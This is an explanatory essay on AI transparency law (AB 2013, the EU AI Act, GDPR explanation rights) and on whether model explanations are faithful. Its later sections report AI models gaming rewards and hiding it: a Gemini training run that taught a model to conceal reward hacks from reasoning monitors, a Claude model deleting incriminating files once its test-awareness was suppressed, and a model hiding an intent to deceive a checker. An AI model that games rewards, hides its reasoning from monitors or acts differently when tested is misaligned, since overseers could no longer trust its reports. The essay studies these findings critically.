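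Regulators can't verify most supply-chain information by testing the model. A model's answers don't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the labellers earned. Regulators may have to rely on complaints from people who know, such as the workers.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. As Shen and colleagues describe it, the summary must cover:

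- the sources of the data and the purpose each one serves;
- the number of data points, for which a general range is enough;
- whether the data include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- whether the data include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- when and how the collection took place;
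- how the developer cleaned or otherwise processed the data;
- whether and how the developer used synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI.

The bill began as a consumer protection measure in January 2024. A state assembly committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data AI products were trained on. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to assess workers and job applicants. Opponents objected to vague definitions and the risk to trade secrets, and legislators weakened the text in response. They replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and exact numbers with ranges, and they exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft.

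OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted documents about their training data by the time Shen and colleagues finished their paper. OpenAI's short document listed only broad categories, such as publicly available data, data from partners and synthetic data. In one brief statement covering services from advertising to YouTube, Google wrote that its datasets "may include or reference" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. The novelist could not learn from any of the three documents whether her book was in the data.

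Elon Musk's company xAI instead sued in federal court in 2025 to block the law, arguing that compulsory disclosure takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. It also argued that the law doesn't make clear how consumers would benefit, so the real beneficiaries would be competitors. The trade secrets argument is hard to reconcile with what other companies have published, since a competitor could learn almost nothing from OpenAI's summary. The argument would be stronger if a court read the law as requiring much more detail than OpenAI gave.

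### Article 53 of the EU's AI Act

The European rules apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider (the Act's word for a developer) of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the results of evaluations, for the authorities to see on request;
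- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using an official template.

Providers of open-source models that do not pose systemic risk are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information on the architecture and use. All providers must publish the summary.

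The template is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training, but the amount of detail varies by data source, so what the novelist could learn depends on how the provider obtained her book.

| Source of the novel | What the summary must contain | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Licence from the rightsholder | Whether the provider has such licences, and for which types of content (text, images and so on) | Nothing about her book, though her publisher would know |
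| Private collection from another company | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Usually very little |
| Large public dataset | Its name and, if available, a link | Whether it contains her book |
| Smaller public dataset | A general description | Very little |
| Website that the provider scraped | Its domain name, if it is in the top 10% by amount of content | That the provider used the site, but not which pages |

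A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used. Suppose a provider used 5 trillion tokens of public text. A collection of 100,000 novels, at about 130,000 tokens each, would contain 13 billion tokens. That is 0.26% of the total, so the provider wouldn't have to name the collection.

Providers also disclose the overall size of their training data only roughly. For text, they choose between less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Providers don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources.

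The rules on synthetic data are more useful. A provider that trained its model on text from another model on the market must name that model and link to its summary, if one exists. *Tracing the Data Trail* warns that biases and undisclosed sources can pass from one model to the next, and the provider's summary at least lets readers identify the model that the text came from.

The bank's regulator would get less information. A supplier that fine-tunes an existing model on loan files has to summarise them only if the change is big enough to make the supplier the provider of a new general-purpose model. Otherwise, Article 53 does not require anyone to describe the files, although they may have shaped the loan assessments more than any other data.

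The European Commission argues that the Act asks only for a summary, and that more detail would harm trade secrets. But the Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped content from a particular website that the summary doesn't list. This is the closest the rules come to membership access, but it is voluntary and lets rightsholders ask about websites, not individual books.

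### Enforcement from August 2026

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably find the information. They must also update the summary if they train a model further on data that change what the summary should say.

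For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these rules. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. He is a lawyer whose firm represents providers, and he describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

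Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models were also asked about safety and security. Many developers had so far published only cursory summaries or none. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* also describes several major companies as slow to comply, but says that Hugging Face had published detailed summaries.

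The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes these letters as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. They are not findings that anyone broke the law, and the Commission has not named the recipients. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may reveal more omissions from training data summaries than any technical test, because an employee who prepared the data knows what is missing.

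### Specification, enforcement and impact

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between data disclosure policies and their aims. One of these, the specification gap, arises when the law requires too little information to achieve its purpose. According to the Commission, the EU summaries should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but a novelist can rarely tell from one whether a provider used her book. The same gap affects checks for bias. An auditor who wants to know whether training data represent the self-employed fairly needs a large random sample or all the data, and AB 2013 and the EU summary provide neither.

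A vague summary may still help the novelist a little. If it names a website that hosts pirated books, she has a reason to write to the developer or sue, and a court may order full access to the training data, which the law itself does not require. But suing is expensive if she only wants to find out whether one book was used.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone makes them disclose accurately. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect cases to fall under California's general law on unfair competition, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. An author could sue only if she lost money because the developer failed to disclose, so showing that the developer had trained on her book wouldn't be enough.

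American food labels inspired many proposals for AI transparency. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later stopped this random checking.

The EU has a responsible authority and much larger fines, but *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the new enforcement team has only 38 people. The AI Office can check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but the European Commission says it will not make a "work-by-work assessment" or check whether a provider used specific content. A summary might therefore pass if what it lists is accurate but it omits much of the training data.

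The impact gap remains even if the disclosed information is sufficient and accurate, because disclosure changes companies' behaviour only if somebody can act on the information. Consumers may not understand a long list of data sources, and they cannot switch to a better model if every developer trains on much of the internet. A loan applicant has even less influence, because the bank chose the model. Shen and colleagues would rather aim disclosures at journalists, researchers and charities who can interpret them for others.

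Companies may also comply with disclosure rules in ways that defeat their purpose. After a US law required food labels to declare sesame, reports of sesame as an ingredient increased, since a company risks less by declaring too much than too little. Google's statement that its data "may include" copyrighted material carries a similarly low risk, but it gives the reader no information because it is true whatever the data contain.

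### Why developers withhold information

Trade secrets are the most common reason for not disclosing training data, and they can be a reasonable one. Outsiders know little about which data made DeepSeek's R1 so good at mathematics and programming, for example, although its weights are public. But the argument is stronger for some details than for others. A competitor could benefit from knowing the proportions in which a developer mixes its data, while it is harder to see how it would gain from learning that the data include a particular novel.

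Developers also have a legal incentive to disclose little, because an honest list of the copyrighted books in their training data could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer may rationally prefer a small penalty for poor disclosure to a large copyright claim. This explains the behaviour more than it justifies it, because the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stay silent.

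Privacy is a better argument against full access. If the supplier published its loan files, it would expose the finances of everyone in them. Even membership access could be harmful. If a model was trained only on the files of people who defaulted, a neighbour who finds out that a woman's file was included also learns that she defaulted. A developer could let people ask only about their own files, and let an auditor examine the data in confidence.

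Security is a reason to withhold some details of the training procedure, such as the figures on computing power that Google declined to give the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It could also be a reason to withhold data sources, since a list of regularly scraped websites shows an attacker where to plant harmful text. But the websites that contribute the most text are mostly well known already, and an attacker can't plant text in data that a developer has finished collecting.

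### Open weights and open source

Companies often call a model open when anyone can download its weights. But the weights don't show what the model learned from, because they contain no links back to the training data (*Tracing the Data Trail*).

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, set stricter disclosure requirements for AI in 2024. Its definition requires developers to release the weights, the code for training and running the model, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers do not have to publish data that they cannot legally share, but they must describe them.

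Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the OSI's definition of open source AI and found that none included the required "data recipe". The ten criteria printed beside this result come from the OSI's older definition for software and do not mention training data, so the finding is based on Mozilla's own assessment of each release.

A model can be open source for the purposes of the AI Act without meeting the OSI's definition. The exemption in Article 53 depends on the licence and on the publication of weights, architecture and information on use. The only information about training data that the provider must publish is a summary. The OSI doesn't require full access to the data either. A developer could meet its requirement by describing a licensed collection of novels in detail, even if a novelist couldn't check whether the collection included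 her book.

Some developers disclose more. Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. The model is Apertus, which the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of public text.

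Apertus also shows why access to data matters more than tests of the model. Its developers used a training method that skips some tokens when adjusting the weights, which makes the model much less likely to reproduce long passages. If a novelist asked Apertus to continue her book, it would probably not reproduce her text even if the book was in the training data. She could search the data instead, though she might need help because there is so much of it. FineWeb, a public dataset of about the same size, takes up 44 terabytes.

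### Full data and a single answer

Suppose the bank's supplier were just as open and published the base model's data, all its loan files and its training code. The regulator might find that loan officers had refused 70% of self-employed applicants but only 40% of employees with similar finances. She would have good reason to expect the model to be biased against the self-employed.

With the data and code, she could then test where the bias came from by removing the suspect files, repeating the fine-tuning and checking whether the model still refused self-employed people more often. If it did, the cause might lie in the base model or in what the training rewarded. *Tracing the Data Trail* describes separating bias in the data from bias in the training as one of the main benefits of knowing where data came from.

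None of this would tell a self-employed applicant why she was refused. The model might have refused her because of debts that would also have led it to refuse an employee. Training on each file slightly adjusts many weights that are also adjusted by training on other files, so there is no record of which files led to which answer.

Retraining the model without the suspect files would be a better test. If the new model approved her, the files may have contributed to the original model's decision to refuse her. But training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two models trained on identical data can disagree about a borderline case. To account for this, someone would have to train several models with the files and several without them, and compare how often each group refused her.

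Even a clear result would only identify the training files that mattered, not which parts of her application the model relied on or how it combined them. To find that out, someone would have to change items in her application and run the model again, or examine its internal calculations, and neither requires the training data.

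## What European law requires: explaining a decision and documenting a system

A refused applicant in the European Union can demand an explanation in some cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her one such right, and the AI Act adds another. The AI Act also requires suppliers to document some systems for the organisations that use them. The duties to explain and to document need separate tests, because a bank's supplier could write perfect documentation while the bank gives the applicant a false reason.

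### What the AI Act means by transparency

The AI Act does not list transparency among its defined terms. The closest it comes to a definition is in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but create no duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27*, transparency means developing and using AI systems in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability". It also means that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work, such as the bank) should know what it can and cannot do, and the people it affects should know their rights.

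This wording in recital 27 comes from ethics guidelines published in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. The guidelines' principles are non-binding under the recital. The wording covers documentation and explanation in the same sentence, without specifying how accurate an explanation must be. Falling short of the recital alone does not break the law, so what counts as a breach depends on the Act's articles.

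### Instructions for the bank

The European Commission's *Article 13* covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight and maintenance. When appropriate, the instructions must also include results for specific groups and information about the training data.

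Much of this would appear in a good model card, but here a mistake can breach the law. Accuracy figures from an earlier version of the loan model would make the instructions incorrect. A supplier that left out the weaker results for self-employed applicants would have to argue that including them was not appropriate, which is hard when the bank lends to such people. A system that returned a score from 1 to 9 without indicating whether a high score was good or bad would fail the design duty.

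It is less clear whether a supplier breaches Article 13 when its model gives a false reason for one refusal. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that some systems may lack this ability. If the supplier writes that each assessment shows why the model made its recommendation, although tests have found that the assessments often omit the real reason, the instructions are incorrect. If the supplier instead warns that the assessment is a draft argument and may not reflect how the model decided, the instructions are correct, and the loan officer can use the text with suitable caution. A supplier might therefore comply with Article 13 by documenting that its model's explanations are unfaithful.

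artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* could support a stricter reading, since its stated aim is to enable deployers to understand how the system works, and a warning about unreliable explanations does little to help them do that. But the article itself requires enough transparency for deployers to use the output, and a bank can use a recommendation without knowing the calculation behind it.

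### When the duties apply

Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it along with the other main rules on high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment's recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also notes that several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that will supervise these systems.

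If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act will apply to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The supplier of the loan model could therefore keep selling new copies after December 2027 without meeting Article 13, provided it sold the first copy before then and did not significantly change the design.

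It is less clear when the Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, takes effect. The amendment did not postpone this article, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers, and any system a bank uses today came onto the market before December 2027. Read literally, these provisions mean that Article 86 is in force but gives a refused applicant little or nothing to rely on yet.

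### Explaining the decision or the model

Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer for an explanation if it used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, she is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

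The bank makes the decision here, and it might describe that decision accurately without knowing how the model reached its recommendation. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the model recommended refusal and that a loan officer agreed because of her debts. If the officer did agree for that reason, the bank has arguably complied, even if the model was reacting to her religion. The bank would be in breach if it said that the officer had decided independently when he signs whatever the model recommends. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which had campaigned for the article, favours a more demanding reading in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), in which the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively.

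Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR often does. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions about them that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This rule can still apply when a loan officer is involved. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

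In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. But until recently it was unclear what an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) had to contain.

### The refused phone contract

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she was not creditworthy enough.

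CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected it from revealing more than it already had. It had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was too little for her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

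That ruling became final, but CK still got nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough. CK challenged this in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
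- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score.

The information CK received indicated very good credit standing, yet the assessment that reached the phone operator had presented CK as unable to afford €10 a month, so the Vienna court suspected that the company's explanation was untrue. It asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled CK to verify the explanation, since otherwise a company could send people false information and the right to an explanation would be useless.

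### The procedure actually applied

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the result. This wording draws partly on the different language versions of Article 15, which are all equally valid. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. The Court also combined the different versions of "meaningful". The Dutch word suggests that the information should be useful and the Romanian that it should be relevant, while the English and German words can also mean that it should be intelligible.

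The judges reasoned that the right to an explanation helps people use Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets them give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the explanation must be concise and in plain language, and it must show which of their data the company used. The company must explain the decision even if its system is complicated.

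For the same reason, a company cannot just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the process. Even if accurate, these would not be concise and intelligible enough. With help, CK might have been able to recalculate her score from everything on the expert's list, but she would not have learned from the formula alone what had counted against her.

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, in which the company tells CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the loan case, the bank might write that the system would have recommended approval if the applicant's debts had been 35% of her income instead of 45%. Researchers test the same kind of claim with counterfactual inputs.

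The judges also dealt with the contradiction between the good score and the refusal. If the company had never given CK the credit profile that it sent to the phone operator, she had a right to see it. If that profile differed from the "equal weighting" result, the company had to explain the difference and how it had obtained the profile.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet's original defence was trade secrecy. Austrian law supported it, because it generally denied people access to their data if access would endanger a company's business or trade secrets. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because it requires the interests to be weighed in each case.

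A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the company must disclose to the person. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have. Secrecy may limit what the person learns, but under the GDPR's recitals it should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information".

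### Faithful and intelligible

The Court's standard requires an explanation to be both accurate and intelligible, although the judgment does not use the term "faithfulness". The accuracy requirement comes from the word "actually". A company does not meet it by describing how it might reasonably have calculated a score if it used a different method.

| What the company sends | Accurate about the actual scoring? | Intelligible? | Likely to meet the standard? |
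|---|---|---|---|
| The complete formula | Yes | No | No |
| A record of every calculation | Yes | No | No |
| "We weighted your data equally", when it used other weights | No | Yes | No |
| The data it used and which changes would have altered the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The standard requires less detail than some technical definitions of faithfulness. A statement about which changes to the data would have altered the result can be true without describing the steps in between. It is unclear whether a company could satisfy the Court with an account that correctly predicts its scores but misdescribes its procedure, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it explains how it adds. The suggestion about changes in the data favours accepting such an account, but the phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" favours rejecting it.

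A greater weakness is that the judgment gives people no clear means of checking an explanation. The Vienna court had asked about this, but the Court's answer covers only what the company must explain. The Court confirmed that people can check whether their personal data are correct. CK could therefore find out that the company had the wrong address for her, but not necessarily whether her address had affected the score as the company claimed. Data protection authorities are better placed because they can demand any information they need for their work. An authority with the formula could recalculate the score and compare the result with the letter.

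### Using the model's own explanation

If a bank sent applicants the explanation that its language model wrote, the text would usually count as intelligible, but it would be much riskier to assume that it describes the procedure actually applied. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom cited religion even when changing the sentence about religion had flipped its decision.

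An omission like this could hide the applicant's best argument. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, including religious beliefs, except under narrow conditions. If her religion changed the outcome but the letter mentions only her debts, she will probably dispute the debts and never learn that the refusal may have been unlawful.

The bank could still use the model's text as a draft and test it. If the text cites the applicant's debts as the reason for refusal, and repeated runs with lower debts produce far fewer refusals, the bank can tell her, based on those runs, that lower debts would probably have changed the outcome. It should also vary the other items in the file. The bank has the duty to explain because it controls the data, so it could hardly defend a false letter by saying that a model wrote it.

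Even a careful bank would have difficulty saying which data the model "used". A scoring formula has a fixed list of factors, but a language model processes everything in the application, including the spelling. The bank could accurately say that the model used all of the applicant's data, but that would not explain the decision to her. To give a useful answer, the bank has to identify the items that affected the decision. If she was near the borderline, it might also have to admit that the model could have approved her on another run.

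### Legal and technical definitions

Computer scientists often complain that such laws use technical words loosely. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that the Act treats "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable. They argue that companies cannot tell what they are liable for and so may invest less. They propose defining each term separately and using standardised, quantitative measures.

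Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, agree that the definitions do not match but dispute what follows from this. Researchers on explainable AI usually treat transparency as a property of an algorithm. In law, transparency concerns how a system, the people who build and use it, and society relate to one another. It also serves other ends, such as establishing who is to blame for a mistake. Gyevnar and colleagues therefore think it is wrong to read the AI Act's transparency requirements as engineering instructions. They would rather ask which designs help or hinder the law's aims.

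They wrote this about a draft of the Act, before the Court had interpreted Article 15(1)(h), but the judgment largely supports them. The Court worked out what an explanation must contain by asking what a person needs to contest a decision. The complaint about uncertainty is still fair, since a supplier cannot easily tell when a system is "sufficiently transparent". But quantitative measures would not necessarily help with explanations. Different ways of scoring faithfulness can rank the same models differently, so a law that prescribed one might reward the wrong systems.

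Explanations still need to be faithful when transparency is defined by its purpose, because an applicant who receives a convincing but false reason will contest the wrong thing. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a related warning from the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who feared that a right to explanation could be an illusion. Companies might keep making poor automated decisions as long as they gave people some explanation, however useless.

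Even a true explanation may not show whether the decision was right. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that three researchers in Germany concluded this about the most popular explanation methods. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of two missed payments still has to find out whether she missed them and whether they justified the refusal. But she now knows what to check, which is most of what the Court wanted the explanation to achieve.

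She has no comparable way to check the explanation itself. Söderlund argues in a doctoral thesis at Lund University on transparency in EU law that transparency to individuals remains relevant but transparency to oversight bodies is crucial. The phone contract case supports this view, because CK could see that her good score did not fit the refusal, but only someone with access to the company's calculations could establish why.

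## How the definitions compare when applied to the same model

The supplier of the bank's loan model can disclose a lot or very little about it, and the model's explanations can be faithful or unfaithful, which gives four combinations. Suppose a sentence about religion makes the model more likely to refuse some applicants. "Disclosed" means the supplier has published an accurate model card, all the loan files and the training code. "Faithful" means the explanations nearly always cite whatever changed the recommendation.

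Three people want to learn about the model. A refused applicant, who represents users, sees only the explanation and public information. An auditor can also run the model on any application she chooses. A regulator can do all of this and also demand unpublished records.

| | Applicant | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and faithful | Religion counted against her | The same, and which loan files may have caused it | The same, and whether the published records are honest |
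| Disclosed but unfaithful | A false reason, and general facts about the model | The effect of religion, if she tests for it, and which files may have caused it | The same, and whether the published records are honest |
| Undisclosed but faithful | Religion counted against her | The same, but not where the bias came from | The same, and its likely source once she has the files |
| Undisclosed and unfaithful | A false reason | The effect of religion, if she tests for it | The same, and its likely source once she has the files |

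What the applicant learns about her own case depends almost entirely on whether her explanation is faithful. She can't tell whether it is, but she can easily see whether the supplier has published a model card. A company therefore gets public credit more readily for disclosure than for faithful explanations, which may be one reason the indexes count disclosure rather than faithfulness.

The auditor depends most on being able to run the model. Arcuschin and colleagues detected the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions without its training data. Faithful explanations would save the auditor time by pointing her to the items worth varying. If they are unfaithful, she might test age, sex and postcode and never think of religion. The loan files could also prompt her to test religion, for example if they show that loan officers refused far more applicants of one faith.

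If the supplier discloses nothing, her results may become outdated without anyone outside the company knowing. She might confirm in March that the explanations are faithful, and the supplier might replace the model in June without announcing it. Her results would then describe a model the bank no longer uses.

If the supplier kept its records, disclosure mostly saves the regulator time and effort. But documents can't replace a faithful explanation, so if the model gives false reasons, she still needs experiments.

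An applicant would probably be better off with an undisclosed model that gives faithful explanations than with a disclosed model that doesn't. An engineer who has to remove the bias might prefer the disclosed one. A person can't follow the model's mechanism step by step in any of the four cases, so all four fail the oldest definition of transparency.

### Real models with both kinds of record

Few models have both a published faithfulness measurement and a full disclosure record. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, are among the best candidates for comparing the definitions because the institute releases their weights, training data and code. OLMo-3.1-32B ranked third or ninth among the 12 models in Young's hint tests, depending on how Young scored the responses.

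OLMo's top-three finish provides almost no evidence about whether openness makes explanations more faithful. A model ranked at random among 12 would finish in the top three a quarter of the time. OLMo also differs from the other models in size, data and training, any of which could affect how often it acknowledges a hint. All 12 models had public weights, so the study included no fully closed model.

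The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a commercial developer on its flagship model, while faithfulness studies test whichever models the researchers chose, so the two don't describe the same thing. DeepSeek scored only 32 out of 100 in the index, but two of its models acknowledged hints more often than average in Young's tests. At most, this shows that a company can disclose little and still release models that often admit to using a planted hint.

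Publishing training data doesn't change the finished model, so it can't make the model's explanations more faithful. If a larger sample showed that disclosure and faithfulness were correlated, the reason would have to be something the developers do. For example, a company that expects outsiders to read its training code might be more careful about what it rewards.

### Training disclosure as evidence about explanations

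Disclosure doesn't make explanations faithful, but it can help outsiders judge how far to trust them. For example, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that detects the tests and prints the expected results.

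Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. Over the course of training:

- words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions;
- the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

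Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have been misled into thinking that the penalty was working. Suppose a batch of answers had 100 hacks at the start, and hacks increased by 26%, as the telltale features did. Of the 126 hacks at the end, about 46 would be unmentioned in the reasoning, up from about 11, and about 80 would be mentioned, down from about 89. Most of the change would be an increase in unmentioned hacks. The actual counts may differ, since a solution can have these features without being a hack.

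Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, though it rests on one comparison. The run was also small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a larger run.

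A supplier could make the same mistake with the loan model by penalising any assessment that gives religion as a reason, hoping to prevent discrimination. The model could then learn to leave religion out of the text while still reacting to it. An auditor who knew about the penalty would give little weight to the absence of religion from the assessments, but one who didn't know might find it reassuring. The EU's public summary would not reveal the penalty, because it covers training data and not what the training rewarded.

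A model's architecture can also affect how much of its reasoning people can read. Most language models have to write their longer reasoning as text, but some designs would let them do much more of it in latent states, which are internal numbers that nobody can read as words. A chain of thought from such a model could look complete but leave out most of the reasoning. Alexa Pan and colleagues have proposed that AI companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow.

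Such information would help in judging the model's explanations in general, but it could not establish whether one applicant's explanation was true. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer's account, since they usually can't tell from a finished model whether a grader saw its reasoning during training.

An explanation can also help an auditor check the documentation. If the supplier states in its documentation that software removes all mention of religion before the model receives an application, but an explanation cites the applicant's religion, the auditor can investigate whether the error is in the software, the documentation or the explanation.

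### What system cards report about faithfulness

A developer can also report whether its model's explanations are faithful, or admit that it doesn't know. Anthropic admits in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that it had no viable evaluation designed to measure faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues quote this admission. Anthropic's best earlier tests had relied on subtle misbehaviour that its recent models rarely showed, so the results were no longer meaningful.

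Anthropic nevertheless expected the model to be "reasonably faithful". Its staff had reviewed a significant part of the data from late in training, and a smaller set of test conversations, without finding reasoning that was clearly misleading about what the model did next. Reviewers using this method would notice if a model wrote that it would approve a loan and then refused it. They would probably miss a case where the model cited an applicant's debts but refused her because of her religion, since the stated reasoning would still be consistent with the refusal.

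The company also used a slightly different definition. It wanted reasoning to be faithful to the model's "actual motivations and future actions", because it reads the reasoning to spot dangerous behaviour. An applicant wants to know about a decision the model has already influenced, so she has no use for information about its future actions.

The same card contains more direct evidence from a test in which Anthropic gave the model 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. The model did not misbehave in any of them, and in more than 80% it wrote that the situation might be a test. The researchers then weakened internal representations linked to tests and fiction. Weakening some of these led the model to misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios, while weakening randomly chosen representations by the same amount produced no misbehaviour.

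In one scenario, the model could delete files that incriminated it. It refused on ethical grounds and did not mention a test. When the researchers weakened a representation that separates tests from ordinary conversations, the model deleted the files. Anthropic treats this as suggestive evidence that the model had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so, but allows that the change might simply have impaired the model's reasoning. If the first interpretation is right, the model's stated reasons were incomplete. The experiment appears in a discussion of evaluation awareness (whether a model can tell that it is being tested), so a reader of only the passage on faithfulness would miss it.

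Users can read Claude Haiku 4.5's chain of thought, but Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (October 2025) briefly warns that its faithfulness is uncertain. The warning is honest and easy to understand, but a bank could not tell from it whether 1% or 50% of the model's explanations are misleading.

The cards published in 2026 include some striking individual findings. akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* reports that Anthropic's card for that model describes a case in which a tool for translating internal activity into words detected an intention to deceive a checker, although the chain of thought did not mention that intention. The tool's output is also an explanation of the model, so its faithfulness needs to be tested too. Google's figures on silent hacking also come from a card.

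Extensive documentation can still omit details of a model's training. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with a lengthy system card in June 2026, but *Behold Mythos!* notes that their architecture, number of parameters, and training data and methods are undisclosed.

Findings like these warn readers that explanations can mislead, but a bank choosing between two models needs rates from the same test. An invented entry for the loan model's card might look like this:

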